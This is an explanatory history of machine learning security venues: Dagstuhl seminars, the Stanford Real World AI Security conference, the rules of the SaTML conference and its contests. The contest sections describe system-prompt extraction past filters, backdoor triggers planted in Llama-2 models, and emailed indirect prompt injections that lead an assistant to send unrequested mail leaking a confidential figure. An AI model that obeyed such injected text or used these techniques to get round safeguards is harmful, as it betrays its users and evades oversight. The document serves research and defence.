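Goodfellow gave the first of seven talks. Steinhardt, Papernot, Aleksander Madry of MIT and a speaker from the Army Research Laboratory followed before lunch, and Song and Evans spoke at the end of the day. In between, the attendees split up for six half-hour discussions, three at a time, on topics they had suggested themselves:

- privacy, resilience and fairness in the first half hour
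- autonomous cyber defence, adversarial reinforcement learning and attacks on training in the second

The rules banned presentations, discouraged self-promotion and let people move between rooms. The slides did not yet list a second leader for the fairness discussion.

Half an hour was too short to settle much, and the organizers promised only a brief statement of the main challenges. The meeting may have mattered more for the people it brought together. Song, Steinhardt and Papernot helped run the NIPS workshop less than three months later, and five of the seven Palo Alto organizers helped run the 2019 ICML workshop.

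### Dagstuhl again, ten years later

Dagstuhl had planned a seminar on the security of machine learning for August 2020 but cancelled it, according to Schloss Dagstuhl's *Security of Machine Learning* (2020). Biggio, Carlini, Laskov and Konrad Rieck organized the replacement, which met from 10 to 15 July 2022. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Security of Machine Learning* (2022) lists 24 participants. Five had attended in 2012, and five worked at companies.

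The seminar report, Biggio, Carlini and colleagues (2022), in *Security of Machine Learning*, returns to many of the subjects of 2012 with different questions:

| Subject | 2012 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees | How to design learning methods with provable security | What kinds of guarantee to expect, and whether anyone can define robustness formally |
| Attackers | How to include an adversary in the learning problem | Which attacks people are likely to use, and what those attacks cost |
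| Transparency | How to make models clear enough to trust | Whether anyone can trust the explanations |
| Benchmarks | How to measure an algorithm's security | How to get away from a few overused datasets |
| Applications | Where else the same problems arise | Why research neglects areas such as finance |

In 2012 the concern was that practitioners distrusted machine learning too much to use it. By 2022 they were using it, but several surveys suggested that they didn't care about its security. One working group blamed researchers for testing attacks on datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR, which are far from what companies deploy. But practitioners may also have judged the danger correctly. Kathrin Grosse presented an interview study with 15 practitioners and a survey of 139, and reported that both poisoning and evasion had occurred in practice, though neither seemed frequent.

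The working group also explained why researchers keep using the old datasets. Testing a company's system without permission can cause legal trouble, and getting permission can take months. The company may also update the system before researchers finish their experiments. The rewards are also small. The group listed four papers that had attacked real systems, each with fewer than 60 citations, and reasoned that once a company fixes a flaw, nobody can try to improve on the attack. The paper on indirect prompt injection, which attacked Bing Chat the following year, was a clear exception.

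In another talk, Giovanni Apruzzese complained about peer review. Top security conferences had rejected one of his papers four times, each time partly because reviewers said it lacked details about the datasets. The details were in the appendix, which apparently no reviewer had read. He argued that reviewers are so used to the standard datasets that they don't ask how they were collected, and are more critical of data they don't recognize. This is one author's account of his own rejections, and conferences often don't require reviewers to read appendices. Still, such an account would be difficult to publish as a research paper, and many in the audience review for these conferences.

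A group that called its session "Letting attackers pay for the beer" discussed how to measure the cost of an attack. It included Carlini, Laskov, David Freeman of Facebook and Kevin Roundy of NortonLifeLock. They reasoned that a real attacker usually has a limited budget and can't see inside the model, so a defence that fails in a white-box test might still make attacks too expensive. For instance, if a company bans accounts that submit many near-copies of the same input, the attacker needs more accounts, and the defender then faces the familiar problem of detecting fake accounts.

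The number of queries an attacker needs also depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose that getting five forbidden uploads past a filter would take 1,000, 5,000, 20,000, 60,000 and 200,000 queries. Someone who needs to get one particular film through a copyright filter might expect to need about the median, 20,000. Someone who would settle for posting any of the five can choose the easiest, which takes 1,000. Evans had made the same point at DLS with his 20 easiest images. The group nevertheless agreed that the mean or median number of queries would be a useful measure in most cases, mainly because the other resources an attack requires are hard to quantify.

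Another group considered malware detectors, which must learn to detect new malware without forgetting the old. An update that catches 50 more new programs but misses 20 it used to catch will improve average accuracy, but it also lets attackers use those 20 again. The group found that existing methods for avoiding such forgetting mostly measure average accuracy and don't account for attackers.

The 2012 participants had hoped that transparency would make learning easier to trust. Rieck warned that explanation methods often contradict one another, and that some produce reasonable-looking explanations even for random models. An attacker may also be able to manipulate the explanation along with the prediction. A working group on explanations therefore wanted them to change whenever a model's output changes, so that tampering would be visible.

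The clearest result of the week was the paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, which appeared at the first SaTML conference in 2023. Schloss Dagstuhl lists it among the seminar's impacts. Five of its six authors had attended the seminar, and they worked for five different employers, three of them companies. The seminar's influence on this paper is easier to believe than its influence on the 2013 evasion paper, whose authors mostly came from two groups that were already close.

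Laskov helped organize another Dagstuhl seminar in November 2025, this time on language models. According to *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models*, by Günnemann, Laskov and colleagues, Eric Wong gave a talk there on impossibility results. Wong, who had co-authored the prize-winning provable defence of 2017, argued that the design of language models makes some jailbreaks inevitable, which is close to the opposite of the hope expressed in the 2012 manifesto.

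### Stanford, June 2026

The Stanford Security Lab held its first Real World AI Security conference from 23 to 25 June 2026. Boneh gave the welcome, chaired the first and last sessions and dealt with sponsors. A program committee chose the talks, aiming to cover the year's most influential results, according to the lab's *The Real World AI Security conference 2026* (2026).

The first day opened with talks on prompt injection. Ben Nassi of Tel Aviv University described the stages of an attack, and Milad Nasr of Anthropic presented the work on adaptive attacks against language model defences. In the session on agents, Johann Rehberger, an independent security practitioner, explained how he had exploited agents that operate computers and write code, and Illia Polosukhin of Near.ai discussed how to build secure ones. Tramèr and Kristopher Reese of Hood College then spoke in a session on trojans,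 another name for backdoors. Prompt injection was a major topic throughout the programme, appearing in the titles of nine of the 29 scheduled talks.

The programme from Stanford Security Lab (2026) gives speakers' affiliations and links to a paper where there is one. Without the session of lightning talks, the numbers are:

| Speaker's affiliation | Talks | Talks with a linked paper |
|---|---|---|
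| University or public research institute | 12 | 10 |
| Company | 11 | 4 |
| Independent practitioner or consultant | 2 | 2 |
| Nonprofit, or more than one affiliation | 4 | 2 |

Some company speakers were researchers rather than practitioners, including Nasr and Carlini, two of the three speakers from Anthropic, who are known for attacking other people's defences. Several others worked on products, and most of those had no paper, so a workshop that selects papers would probably not have included them. Neha Sharma and Nicolas Lidzborski described how Google Workspace defends against indirect prompt injection, and Adrian Spânu and Thomas Shadwell of OpenAI talked about real attacks on agents.

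But the audience had to take much of this on trust. A company has an obvious reason to make its own defences sound effective, and without a paper, outsiders have little to test. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked strong in their designers' own tests, so the listeners had good reason to want details.

Beliz Kaleli of the security company Palo Alto Networks and Giancarlo Pellegrino of the German research centre CISPA gave two of the talks that came with papers, both on prompt injection found on real websites. In his AISec keynote eight years earlier, Papernot had asked for better records of what attackers do. Security companies are well placed to collect such records because they see their customers' traffic.

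### Getting an invitation

Organizers can only invite people they know of, whereas anyone can submit a paper to DLSP, whose reviewers don't see the authors' names. Of the 24 people at Dagstuhl in 2022, 19 worked in Europe and five in the United States, while the 2012 workshop had included one researcher from China. At Stanford, seven of the 12 session chairs also gave talks, and Carlini, Pellegrino and Vitaly Shmatikov had all been at Dagstuhl four years earlier. The participant lists don't show who declined an invitation, so the organizers may not be fully responsible for how narrow the groups were.

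Dagstuhl partly remedies this by letting junior researchers apply to join some seminars "even if they are not on the radar of the organizers", according to the page for a seminar on cryptographic protocols by Gregersen, Oechsner and colleagues. Stanford invites nominations for its next speakers, though candidates still need someone to nominate them. In 2026 it also set aside half an hour for an open session of five-minute talks without slides, with room for at most six speakers.

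## The founding and rules of the SaTML conference

Nicolas Papernot announced the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) seven weeks before the 2022 Dagstuhl seminar. The conference would cover much the same subjects as the seminar, and anyone could submit a paper. It would first meet in February 2023, with Papernot and Patrick McDaniel as chairs of the program committee. McDaniel had supervised Papernot's doctorate. Each had organized a meeting between the two fields in 2017, Papernot the workshop at NIPS and McDaniel the one in Palo Alto.

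The call for papers, *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2022), listed three aims for the conference: to study the vulnerabilities of learning systems in theory and practice, to explore how robust they are, and to help develop "a unified, coherent scientific community". AISec, DLSP and the workshops at NeurIPS already served the first two aims, so the third was probably the main reason for starting a new conference. Papernot didn't explain in the call why the community wasn't already unified.

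At the second edition, in Toronto in April 2024, he said that the community he and others had begun to assemble at workshops and at conferences in both fields "now has its own home" (quoted in Wyllie, 2024, *Secure and Trustworthy ML 2024*). By this account, SaTML gave a permanent place to people who already knew one another. The first volume of proceedings supports this, since it includes papers by three of McDaniel's six fellow organizers from Palo Alto (Kamalika Chaudhuri, David Evans and Somesh Jha), as well as by Carlini and Lowd (IEEE, 2023).

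### Rules from both fields

Papernot and McDaniel took most of their rules from security conferences. The table lists the main rules in IEEE SaTML's 2023 call for papers, *IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, and which field's researchers would have found each one familiar.

| Rule in 2023 | Familiar from |
|---|---|
| Authors submit through the website OpenReview | Machine learning |
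| Authors exchange messages with reviewers and can change the paper in response | Machine learning, especially ICLR |
| Papers have up to 12 pages of text in IEEE's two-column format | Security |
| Authors may submit SoK papers, which organize and test existing work | Security |
| Authors attach the reviews from the paper's last rejection | Security |
| Reviewers can ask for a major revision | Security |
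| A shepherd oversees the last small changes | Security |
| Authors and reviewers don't know each other's names | Both |

Authors could also submit position papers of at least five pages, a type that AISec had accepted in 2008. While their paper was under review, they could give talks about it, post it online and warn a company about a vulnerability they had found. Being allowed to warn companies matters most to researchers who attack commercial systems, since they would otherwise have to keep quiet for months about a flaw that criminals might also find.

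A major revision was the least familiar idea for machine learning researchers, whose conferences usually just accepted or rejected a paper. At SaTML, the reviewers write a detailed summary of the changes they expect, the authors get a limited time to make them, and the same reviewers then accept or reject the new version. Major revisions were common in security. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (2023) gave 141 that year and accepted 196 papers. *NDSS’25 Statistics* (Okhravi and Pöpper, 2025) reports that NDSS accepted 87.3% of the papers that went through a major revision, compared with about 16% of all submissions. SaTML promised invitations to revise to only "a limited number" of papers.

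### A rejected paper and its old reviews

Suppose a security conference has just rejected a paper on a new detector for adversarial examples. One reviewer objected that the authors had tested the detector only against attackers who didn't know about it, a mistake Carlini and Wagner had found in many earlier defences. Another wrote that the method was already known, but had confused it with a similar one for audio.

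If the next conference doesn't ask about earlier submissions, the authors can ignore both reviews and hope for better luck. Suppose each new group of reviewers has a 60% chance of noticing the missing test. The chance that three groups all notice it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so authors who send the same paper to three conferences have about a 78% chance of reaching at least one group that misses it.

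SaTML's rule makes this much harder. The authors must attach the old reviews, unedited except for the removal of names, and describe how they have responded. The new reviewers then know about the missing test even if they would never have thought of it. If the authors run the test and find that the detector catches 60% of attacks instead of 95%, they can report the lower figure and argue that the detector is still useful. If they give the old paper a new title to hide the resubmission and the chairs find out, the chairs can reject it without further consideration.

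The rule makes good criticism harder to ignore, but it also requires authors to attach mistaken reviews. Authors can explain the mistake, though the new reviewers still begin with a doubt they might not have had otherwise.

The rule also has a gap, because authors attach only the reviews from the most recent rejection. If one conference rejects a paper for a missing test, and a second overlooks the missing test but rejects the paper for poor writing, SaTML's reviewers will see only the complaints about the writing.

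### Raleigh and Toronto

The first SaTML met in Raleigh, North Carolina, from 8 to 10 February 2023. Its proceedings contain 40 papers in nine sessions:

| Session | Papers |
|---|---|
| Integrity at inference (mostly evasion attacks and robustness) | 9 |
| Integrity at training time (poisoning and backdoors) | 3 |
| Verification | 5 |
| Privacy | 5 |
| Distributed and collaborative learning | 4 |
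| Model governance | 4 |
| Fairness | 4 |
| Interpretability and explainability | 4 |
| Responsible AI | 2 |

A quarter of the papers were in the sessions on fairness, interpretability and responsible AI, topics that often don't involve an attacker. One was about how wealth changes over generations. It would have been unusual at AISec, but the founders had put "trustworthy" in the conference's name as well as "secure". No paper had "SoK" in its title, though two were surveys.

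Twelve of the 40 papers had at least one author at a company. Researchers from one of these companies wrote in Arthur's *Reflections on SaTML 2023* (2023) that many practitioners attended, including some from Nvidia and Intuit, and that the conference felt practical without large technology companies dominating it.

The Toronto conference, which Papernot co-chaired with Carmela Troncoso of the Swiss university EPFL, published 34 papers. Wyllie doesn't report how many papers authors submitted, so the fall from 40 to 34 could mean stricter reviewing or less interest.

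Jha gave the first keynote, on watermarks that identify text or pictures as the work of an AI system. He described several ways to remove them and then discussed forgery. For example, someone could write a damaging article about themselves, add the watermark of a company's model and sue the company. The next day, Inioluwa Deborah Raji spoke about audits of AI systems, which she said should make someone accountable as well as measure performance. The session that followed covered forensic analysis, which means finding out why a model produced a particular output or failed.

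The third day was mostly about attacks. Eleanor Clifford, a doctoral student at Cambridge, presented ImpNet, a backdoor inserted through the compiler, the program that turns a model's code into machine instructions. Unlike BadNets, ImpNet works even if nobody tampered with the training, so inspecting the training data won't reveal it. Clifford advised people not to accept a proprietary compiler unless they, or someone they trusted, had audited it.

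### Early rejection, and two weeks to change the paper

By the third edition, at the University of Copenhagen from 9 to 11 April 2025, SaTML had moved from OpenReview to HotCRP, the reviewing software that IEEE S&P uses. According to IEEE SaTML's *3rd IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, each paper first got two reviews. If the program chairs then saw no way for it to be accepted, they rejected it without assigning more reviewers.

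Security conferences had used similar methods to cope with growing numbers of submissions. USENIX (2023) describes a two-round process for that year's symposium, which received a record number. For 2025, however, SaTML's organizers adapted a policy from the machine learning conference NeurIPS, letting authors use language models if they took responsibility for everything in the paper.

Authors still had to attach their old reviews. Since the chairs had only two new reviews at first, they might easily treat an old one as a third opinion. This would help reviewers who had noticed a real flaw but hurt authors whose reviewer had confused two methods.

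For the 2026 edition, IEEE SaTML's *4th IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* gives this timetable:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Papers due | 24 September 2025 |
| Early rejections | 29 October |
| Interactive discussion and revision | 19 November to 3 December |
| Decisions | 10 December |
| Conference | 23 to 25 March 2026 |

Authors who received an early rejection lost five weeks instead of eleven. They could also submit straight away to the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026* gives 6 November as the last day to register a paper for the symposium's second deadline, so authors rejected in December were too late.

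The remaining authors had two weeks to answer the reviewers through anonymous messages and revise their papers. If the paper on the imagined detector lacked an important test, a reviewer could ask for it in November and read the result before the decision. This seems a better use of everyone's time than a short rebuttal in which authors promise to run the test later, though two weeks is not long for an experiment that needs a lot of computing. Papers that needed more work could still be given a major revision.

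### Munich and the plans for Reykjavik

Konrad Rieck, who had helped organize the 2022 Dagstuhl seminar, chaired the program committee for the Munich conference with Rachel Cummings of Columbia University, according to BIFOLD's *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions* (2026). Rieck researches security and machine learning, and Cummings researches privacy.

IEEE SaTML's *Program* lists 21 papers for the opening day. Five were about attacking, protecting or identifying language models, while none of the 40 titles in 2023 had mentioned language models. Authors had begun to use the "SoK" and position paper categories, with two papers in each. The day also included two of SaTML's attack and defence contests.

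Several of the papers combined a method from one field with a question from the other. Chong Xiang and colleagues wanted a guarantee for systems that look up documents before answering a question, one that would hold even if an attacker had planted some of the documents. Their system, RobustRAG, splits the documents into groups, has the language model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers. One planted document can therefore affect at most one of the separate answers. For some questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove a minimum quality for the final answer even against an attacker who knew exactly how the system worked, as long as the number of planted documents was limited. Wong and Kolter had sought the same kind of guarantee for small changes to images, but a real attacker might well plant documents.

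François Frankart and colleagues studied fraud detectors for the Ethereum blockchain. Researchers usually let an attacker alter the numbers a model receives, but a fraudster on Ethereum can't do so directly, because the detector calculates those numbers from real transactions, which cost money and have to be valid. Frankart and colleagues therefore designed an attack that makes extra transactions. With two or three extra transactions, it succeeded 78.4% of the time against one type of detector. Another type resisted 85.2% of attacks and also detected ordinary fraud well.

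Yizhu Wang and colleagues, including David Wagner, presented DataFilter, which removes hidden instructions from text before a language model reads it. They reported that it reduced successful prompt injections to near zero on several benchmarks. Nasr and colleagues had broken defences whose figures were similar, so attacks by other people will be a better test of DataFilter.

Elnaz Rabieinejad Balagafsheh and colleagues questioned 20 chief information security officers in Canada about generative AI. The officers' organizations were best prepared to check a system before putting it into use and worst prepared to monitor it afterwards. Few recorded the prompts a system received or the tools it used, so the organizations relied largely on people to notice an attack.

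The fifth SaTML will meet in Reykjavik in early May 2027. Submissions are now in the discussion phase, which ends on 9 December 2026, and decisions are due a week later. Under the timetable in IEEE SaTML (2026), authors asked for a revision have about five weeks, until 21 January, to submit it. The timetable also includes deadlines for artifacts (the code and data behind a paper), whose final versions go into the public archive Zenodo.

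Since 2023, the organizers have added a heading for the use of trustworthy machine learning in cybersecurity to the list of topics. The 2027 edition also has its own workshops. One of them, WICE, covers how to measure and reward each participant's contribution when several parties train a model together.

### Whether the field needed its own conference

Because SaTML is archival, publishing there means giving up the much larger audience of a conference like ICLR. In 2025, ICLR accepted 3,704 papers, about a hundred times as many as SaTML had published in Toronto, and NDSS accepted 211. A machine learning researcher who designs a defence without any special interest in security might come across a paper on better testing at ICLR, but is less likely to travel to a small conference to hear about it.

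Publishing at SaTML also puts authors at a career disadvantage, because Berger's rankings don't count its papers. A doctoral student with a strong result would usually be wise to try one of the main conferences first.

Security researchers can no longer say that their own conferences neglect machine learning security, either. The NDSS Symposium says the security of machine learning and language models has become the most common topic among its submissions. The AISec organizers' complaint that the two fields neglected each other was probably already a weaker argument for a new venue when SaTML began than it had been in 2017.

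The size of the older conferences is a better argument for SaTML. ICLR had 18,325 reviewers in 2025, 9,375 more than in 2024, so more than half had not reviewed for it the year before. A paper on a new defence could easily get reviewers who had never tried to break one. The NDSS organizers, who had many more papers to review than before, wrote of "reviewer fatigue". SaTML looks for reviewers who have both published and reviewed at venues in security, privacy and machine learning. Such reviewers probably notice more of the mistakes common in this field, but nobody has shown this by having them and other reviewers judge the same papers.

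A smaller conference can also take papers that don't fit well elsewhere. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, which came out of the Dagstuhl seminar, appeared in Raleigh, and the Canadian interviews appeared in Munich. Either might have found a place at a main security conference, but few, if any, other conferences have reviewers who expect to judge proofs about robustness alongside studies of practitioners and papers on fairness.

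The founders don't seem to have intended to withdraw from the older venues, judging by what Papernot did next. TrustAI Deep Indaba's *Keynote Announcement* (2023) describes him as an associate chair of IEEE S&P and an area chair of NeurIPS in the year SaTML began, and he is now a program chair of IEEE S&P 2027. Wagner co-wrote two of the papers presented on the opening day in Munich and another that won recognition at AISec that November. But established researchers like these can publish wherever they like with little risk, so their choices are a poor guide to what other researchers do.

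The separation probably hurts security researchers less than machine learning researchers, because SaTML has become more like a security conference since 2023. It has changed its reviewing software, adopted early rejection and added cybersecurity to its topics. The schedule at least gives machine learning researchers a reason to come, since NeurIPS announced its decisions on 24 September 2026, five days before papers for Reykjavik were due. But authors who wanted to submit a rejected NeurIPS paper had to register its title, abstract and authors with SaTML by 22 September, two days before they heard from NeurIPS.

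## Attack and defence competitions run by the conferences

A reviewer who reads about a new defence has to judge, usually without running any code, whether its designers attacked it hard enough. In a contest, other teams attack the defence and the organizers count how often they succeed. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, explain that designers may test a defence only against weak attacks, while an opposing team that wants to win has a reason to find a stronger one. Kurakin and colleagues consider a contest less conclusive than a proof but much closer to real conditions than a designer's own tests.

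NeurIPS (2026) accepted 16 contests on a wide range of subjects for the tenth edition of its competition track. SaTML's *Competition Track* lists four contests for the Munich conference, all on security or privacy.

### Altered photographs at NIPS 2017

Google Brain organized the 2017 contest, in which teams submitted programs to three tracks:

- untargeted attacks, which alter a picture so that a classifier gives it any wrong label
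- targeted attacks, which make the classifier give a label chosen in advance
- defences, which try to label the altered pictures correctly

The organizers collected 5,000 photographs that had never appeared in a public dataset and kept them secret. For each batch of 100, they randomly chose whether a pixel could change by at most 4, 8, 12 or 16 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Attack programs had 500 seconds per batch and could not query the defences, so teams made them fool classifiers of their own choosing, hoping the same pictures would also fool other teams' classifiers.

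By the deadline on 1 October 2017, the organizers had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. They ran every defence on the pictures from every attack. For a defence d, the score was

score(d) = average over all attacks a and pictures I of [d(a(I)) is correct],

where the bracket counts as 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it isn't. The organizers scored attacks in the same way, by how often they succeeded across all defences. After the contest, they also worked out how each defence did against its most damaging attack, and how each untargeted attack did against the defence that resisted it best:

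| Submission | Place in its track | Average score | Score against its hardest opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence by TSAIL | 1st | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Defence by Rafael Moraes | 24th | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Best baseline defence | 56th | 77.3% | 1.9% |
| Untargeted attack by TSAIL | 1st | 78.2% | 13.6% |
| Untargeted attack by Sangxia Huang | 2nd | 77.7% | 34.1% |

Judging by the raw scores, 145 attacks counted towards the defence ranking after the organizers left out programs that failed on some pictures. A defence could label 96% of pictures correctly against 144 of these attacks and 12% against the last one, and still average 95.4%, although a real attacker would use the last one. If each defence had been ranked by its accuracy against the attack that worked best on it, the defence in 24th place would have won.

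The baseline was at a disadvantage because other teams could build attacks directly on the model, which its designers published after the first development round, as they acknowledge in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017).

TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won all three tracks. Its defence was a denoiser, a network that tries to remove the attacker's changes before the picture reaches a classifier. The team altered 20,000 photographs with known attacks and trained the denoiser on them. During training, the team compared what a classifier computed from the cleaned picture with what it computed from the original, and found that this worked better than comparing the two pictures pixel by pixel. The runners-up in the defence track resized each picture and padded its edges at random, so that an attacker couldn't predict exactly what the classifier would receive.

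For its attacks, TSAIL changed the usual method of following the gradient. At each step t, the untargeted attack updates a running total g and then the picture x:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇J(xₜ)/‖∇J(xₜ)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

J measures how wrong the classifier's answer is, and ∇J is its gradient. The constant μ sets how much of the earlier total to keep (TSAIL kept all of it), and α is a tenth of the permitted change, because the attack takes ten steps. Suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel is +0.3, then +0.2, then −0.1. The ordinary method would darken the pixel at the third step, but the running total is still positive, at 0.4, so this attack keeps brightening it. This makes the attack less likely to produce a change that works only against the classifier it was built on. TSAIL also attacked eight classifiers at once, reasoning that a picture that fooled all of them would probably fool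 a ninth.

Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested the winning denoiser after its team published it. They applied an unmodified standard gradient attack to the denoiser and classifier together, changing each pixel by at most 4 steps, the smallest limit in the contest. Accuracy fell to 0%. This doesn't contradict the 95.3%, because contestants had to attack without seeing inside the defence.

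Attacks that did not use the defences' internal details also improved. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) reported a new method that succeeded 73.0% of the time against a set of the contest's top defences and baselines, compared with 66.4% for TSAIL's winning attack.

### Guarding a secret at SaTML 2024

In a capture-the-flag contest, a security tradition, players try to steal a hidden piece of text. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which the text was a six-character secret in a language model's system prompt, the instructions a developer gives the model before any user writes to it.

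Teams first built defences for GPT-3.5, Llama-2 or both. A defence could contain extra instructions, a short program that filtered the model's replies, and a second filter that used a language model. A model that refused every request would never reveal its secret, so the organizers also checked that each defended model still answered ordinary questions. They accepted 44 of the 72 defences submitted by 39 teams.

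Attackers could then practise on each defence as much as they liked, with random secrets, before trying to extract the real one. They had ten guesses at it. A team that used c chats to break a defence received

(max(0, 1050 − 50c) + b) × 0.85ⁿ points,

where b was a bonus for being among the first and n was the number of teams that had broken the defence so far. If two teams broke a defence and the first had needed three chats, it normally got (1050 − 150 + 200) × 0.85², or about 795 points. This rewarded attackers for working on defences that few others could break. Defenders were ranked by the last factor alone, so the best defence was the one that the fewest teams had broken.

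The attackers broke all 44 defences. Only 4% of their 137,063 chats extracted a secret, but 35 teams broke at least one defence. Many teams got the model to express the secret in a form that the filter didn't recognize. Persistence also helped, as 15% of successful chats contained at least four messages from the attacker, compared with about 6% of the others.

Some defences helped attackers by reacting differently when the true secret appeared in a reply. An attacker could use this to check a guess without using up one of the ten allowed. All three winning defences used decoys, which were false secrets for the model to give away. Decoys suit a contest with limited guesses, but they might do less to protect a customer database, where a thief can often check what is real.

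Debenedetti and colleagues released the chats and the defences, and their paper appeared at NeurIPS that year. They warn that the data covers only the theft of a short string. Filtering out six known characters is easier than recognizing misinformation, but the defences still failed to do it.

### Searching for planted triggers

In the second SaTML contest of 2024, contestants had to find secret backdoor triggers in five copies of a Llama-2 model. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, describe training each copy to refuse harmful requests while poisoning a quarter of its training data. The poisoning made each copy comply with any harmful request that ended with its own trigger.

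A separate model scored the answers for safety, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. The average scores, summed over the five models, were 12.0 without a trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The best of the 12 valid submissions scored −33.4 and the second best scored −29.7. The second-best submission matched one trigger exactly and differed from another by only an exclamation mark.

These are impressive results, given that a trigger could have up to 15 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000. But both leading teams relied on having five models that differed mainly in their triggers. They compared the numbers each model uses to represent a token, and looked for tokens whose numbers had shifted unusually far in one model. Rando and colleagues point out that someone who downloads a single suspicious model can't do this. The organizers had also revealed a month before the deadline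 that some triggers were readable English, and the runner-up used this hint to complete one trigger.

A 2026 SaTML contest on a similar task attracted many more people. Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues planted triggers in 45 models that forecast spacecraft measurements (*Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, 2026). When a certain pattern appeared in the input, the model repeated it in the forecast, which could mislead mission controllers. The 217 teams had to reconstruct the patterns.

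The organizers measured the average error as a fraction of each pattern's range. A team that submitted only zeros would have scored 0.173, and the organizers' own method scored 0.150. The winner reached 0.044, but only half the teams did better than the all-zero score. Many of the teams that beat the organizers' method had reused a solution published by one contestant, and only 14 teams improved on that solution. The contest therefore produced far fewer independent ideas than there were teams. The winner also assumed that a person had designed the triggers and would have chosen simple shapes such as rectangles and triangles, but a real attacker could choose less regular ones.

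Another contest, the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), gave contestants language models with backdoors, which they had to make safe without the training data or the triggers. It ranked nine teams by a score that combines usefulness with resistance to the backdoor. The winners scored 91.0, while models that had never had a backdoor scored 87.5. Because the score also rewards ordinary accuracy, part of that lead may come from making the models better at the tasks. On both text-generation tasks, the winners finished slightly behind the organizers' simple baseline, which averaged several of the compromised models.

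### Emails to an assistant

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest linked to SaTML 2025 on indirect prompt injection. Contestants wrote an email to a simulated user whose assistant could read and send mail. To succeed, the message had to reach the assistant, get past a defence and make the assistant send a particular email that the user hadn't asked for. The organizers supplied the defences and told contestants how they worked, but withheld some details, including the assistant's instructions.

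Over two phases, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts, using 208,095 different prompts. In the first phase, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded completely, but contestants could try again as often as they liked. In the most complex scenario, an attack also had to make the assistant copy a confidential figure from another message into the email. With GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams that tried this scenario eventually got past a commercial text classifier, 32% got past a second language model that judged each email, and 17% got past all the defences combined. Across the first phase, teams that beat the classifier needed 89 attempts on average, and those that beat the judging model needed 506.

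Attackers also had to compromise, because a blunt command was more likely to work on the assistant but also more likely to be detected. The assistant tried to send an email in about 19% of the attempts that a defence detected, but in only 4% of those that went undetected.

Before the second phase, Abdelnabi and colleagues strengthened the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. Nobody in that phase got past the full set of defences protecting GPT-4o-mini. The researchers had changed so much at once that they can't say which improvement mattered most. The second phase was also shorter and drew about a quarter as many attempts as the first, so less effort by the attackers may explain some of the difference.

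Other large contests have had no defending side. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues) describes a contest that collected 1.8 million attacks in a month on agents built on 22 language models. More than 60,000 of the attacks succeeded. Such a contest is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to invent a defence.

### Playing against a defence that can't change

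In the capture-the-flag contest, a team whose filter failed on the first day could not repair it. A company could change its filter or, as the Dagstuhl group suggested, ban accounts that keep sending similar inputs. A contest may therefore make a defence look weaker than it would be if someone were monitoring it and responding to attacks. The second phase of LLMail-Inject gave defenders one chance to respond, more than most contests offer but much less than a security team has.

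Other rules handicap the attackers. At NIPS they had an average of five seconds per picture, whereas Carlini and Wagner spent about an hour on a single recording. In a 2026 contest at CVPR, a computer vision conference, each team could submit at most twice a day, according to the *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026). A patient criminal faces no such limit, but organizers need one to stop teams from using the scoreboard to work out the hidden answers.

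The attacks collected in a contest also become outdated. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed their collected emails against models that had not taken part. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, followed 32% of the replayed attacks, compared with fewer than 5% of those in earlier benchmarks. GPT-5 followed about 23% of the replayed attacks. These were written for other models, so attacks written for GPT-5 would probably succeed more often.

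In Berkeley RDI Center's *AgentCTF × AgentXploit* (2026), another of the SaTML contests, participants built AI agents that look for and exploit publicly disclosed flaws in software, including other agents. Unlike a saved email, such an agent can adapt to a new target, so organizers could run it again against each new defence without recruiting hundreds of people.

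## Systematization-of-knowledge papers on attacks against machine learning

A contest compares a few dozen defences on one task, but designers test most attacks and defences only in separate papers. They use different data and make different assumptions about the attacker, so readers can't directly compare the reported results. To address this problem, security researchers write **systematization-of-knowledge (SoK) papers**, which organize and test existing work instead of adding a new method.

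### A place for work that isn't new

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy introduced systematization-of-knowledge (SoK) papers in 2010. The idea came from a November 2008 workshop on the science of security, according to the online index *Systematizing Systematization of Knowledge*. In the symposium's *Systematization of Knowledge Frequently Asked Questions*, the 2010 organizers wrote that researchers seemed to forget earlier work and to produce too many small results that didn't improve general understanding. They partly blamed the leading security conferences, including their own, for focusing mainly on new research.

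The same committee would review SoK papers and research papers but judge them by separate criteria, and an SoK paper wouldn't displace a research paper from the programme. The organizers could only hope that hiring committees would value an SoK paper as highly as ordinary research. They expected to accept two to four SoK papers. The index lists 12 for the 2024 symposium.

The rules on surveys have since become stricter. An early version of the call, reproduced in SoS-VO's *IEEE Papers*, welcomed surveys that offered useful perspectives. The symposium's 2026 *Call for Papers* warns that a survey without new insight may not even get a full review. An SoK paper should offer at least one of the following:

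- an important new viewpoint on a major, established research area
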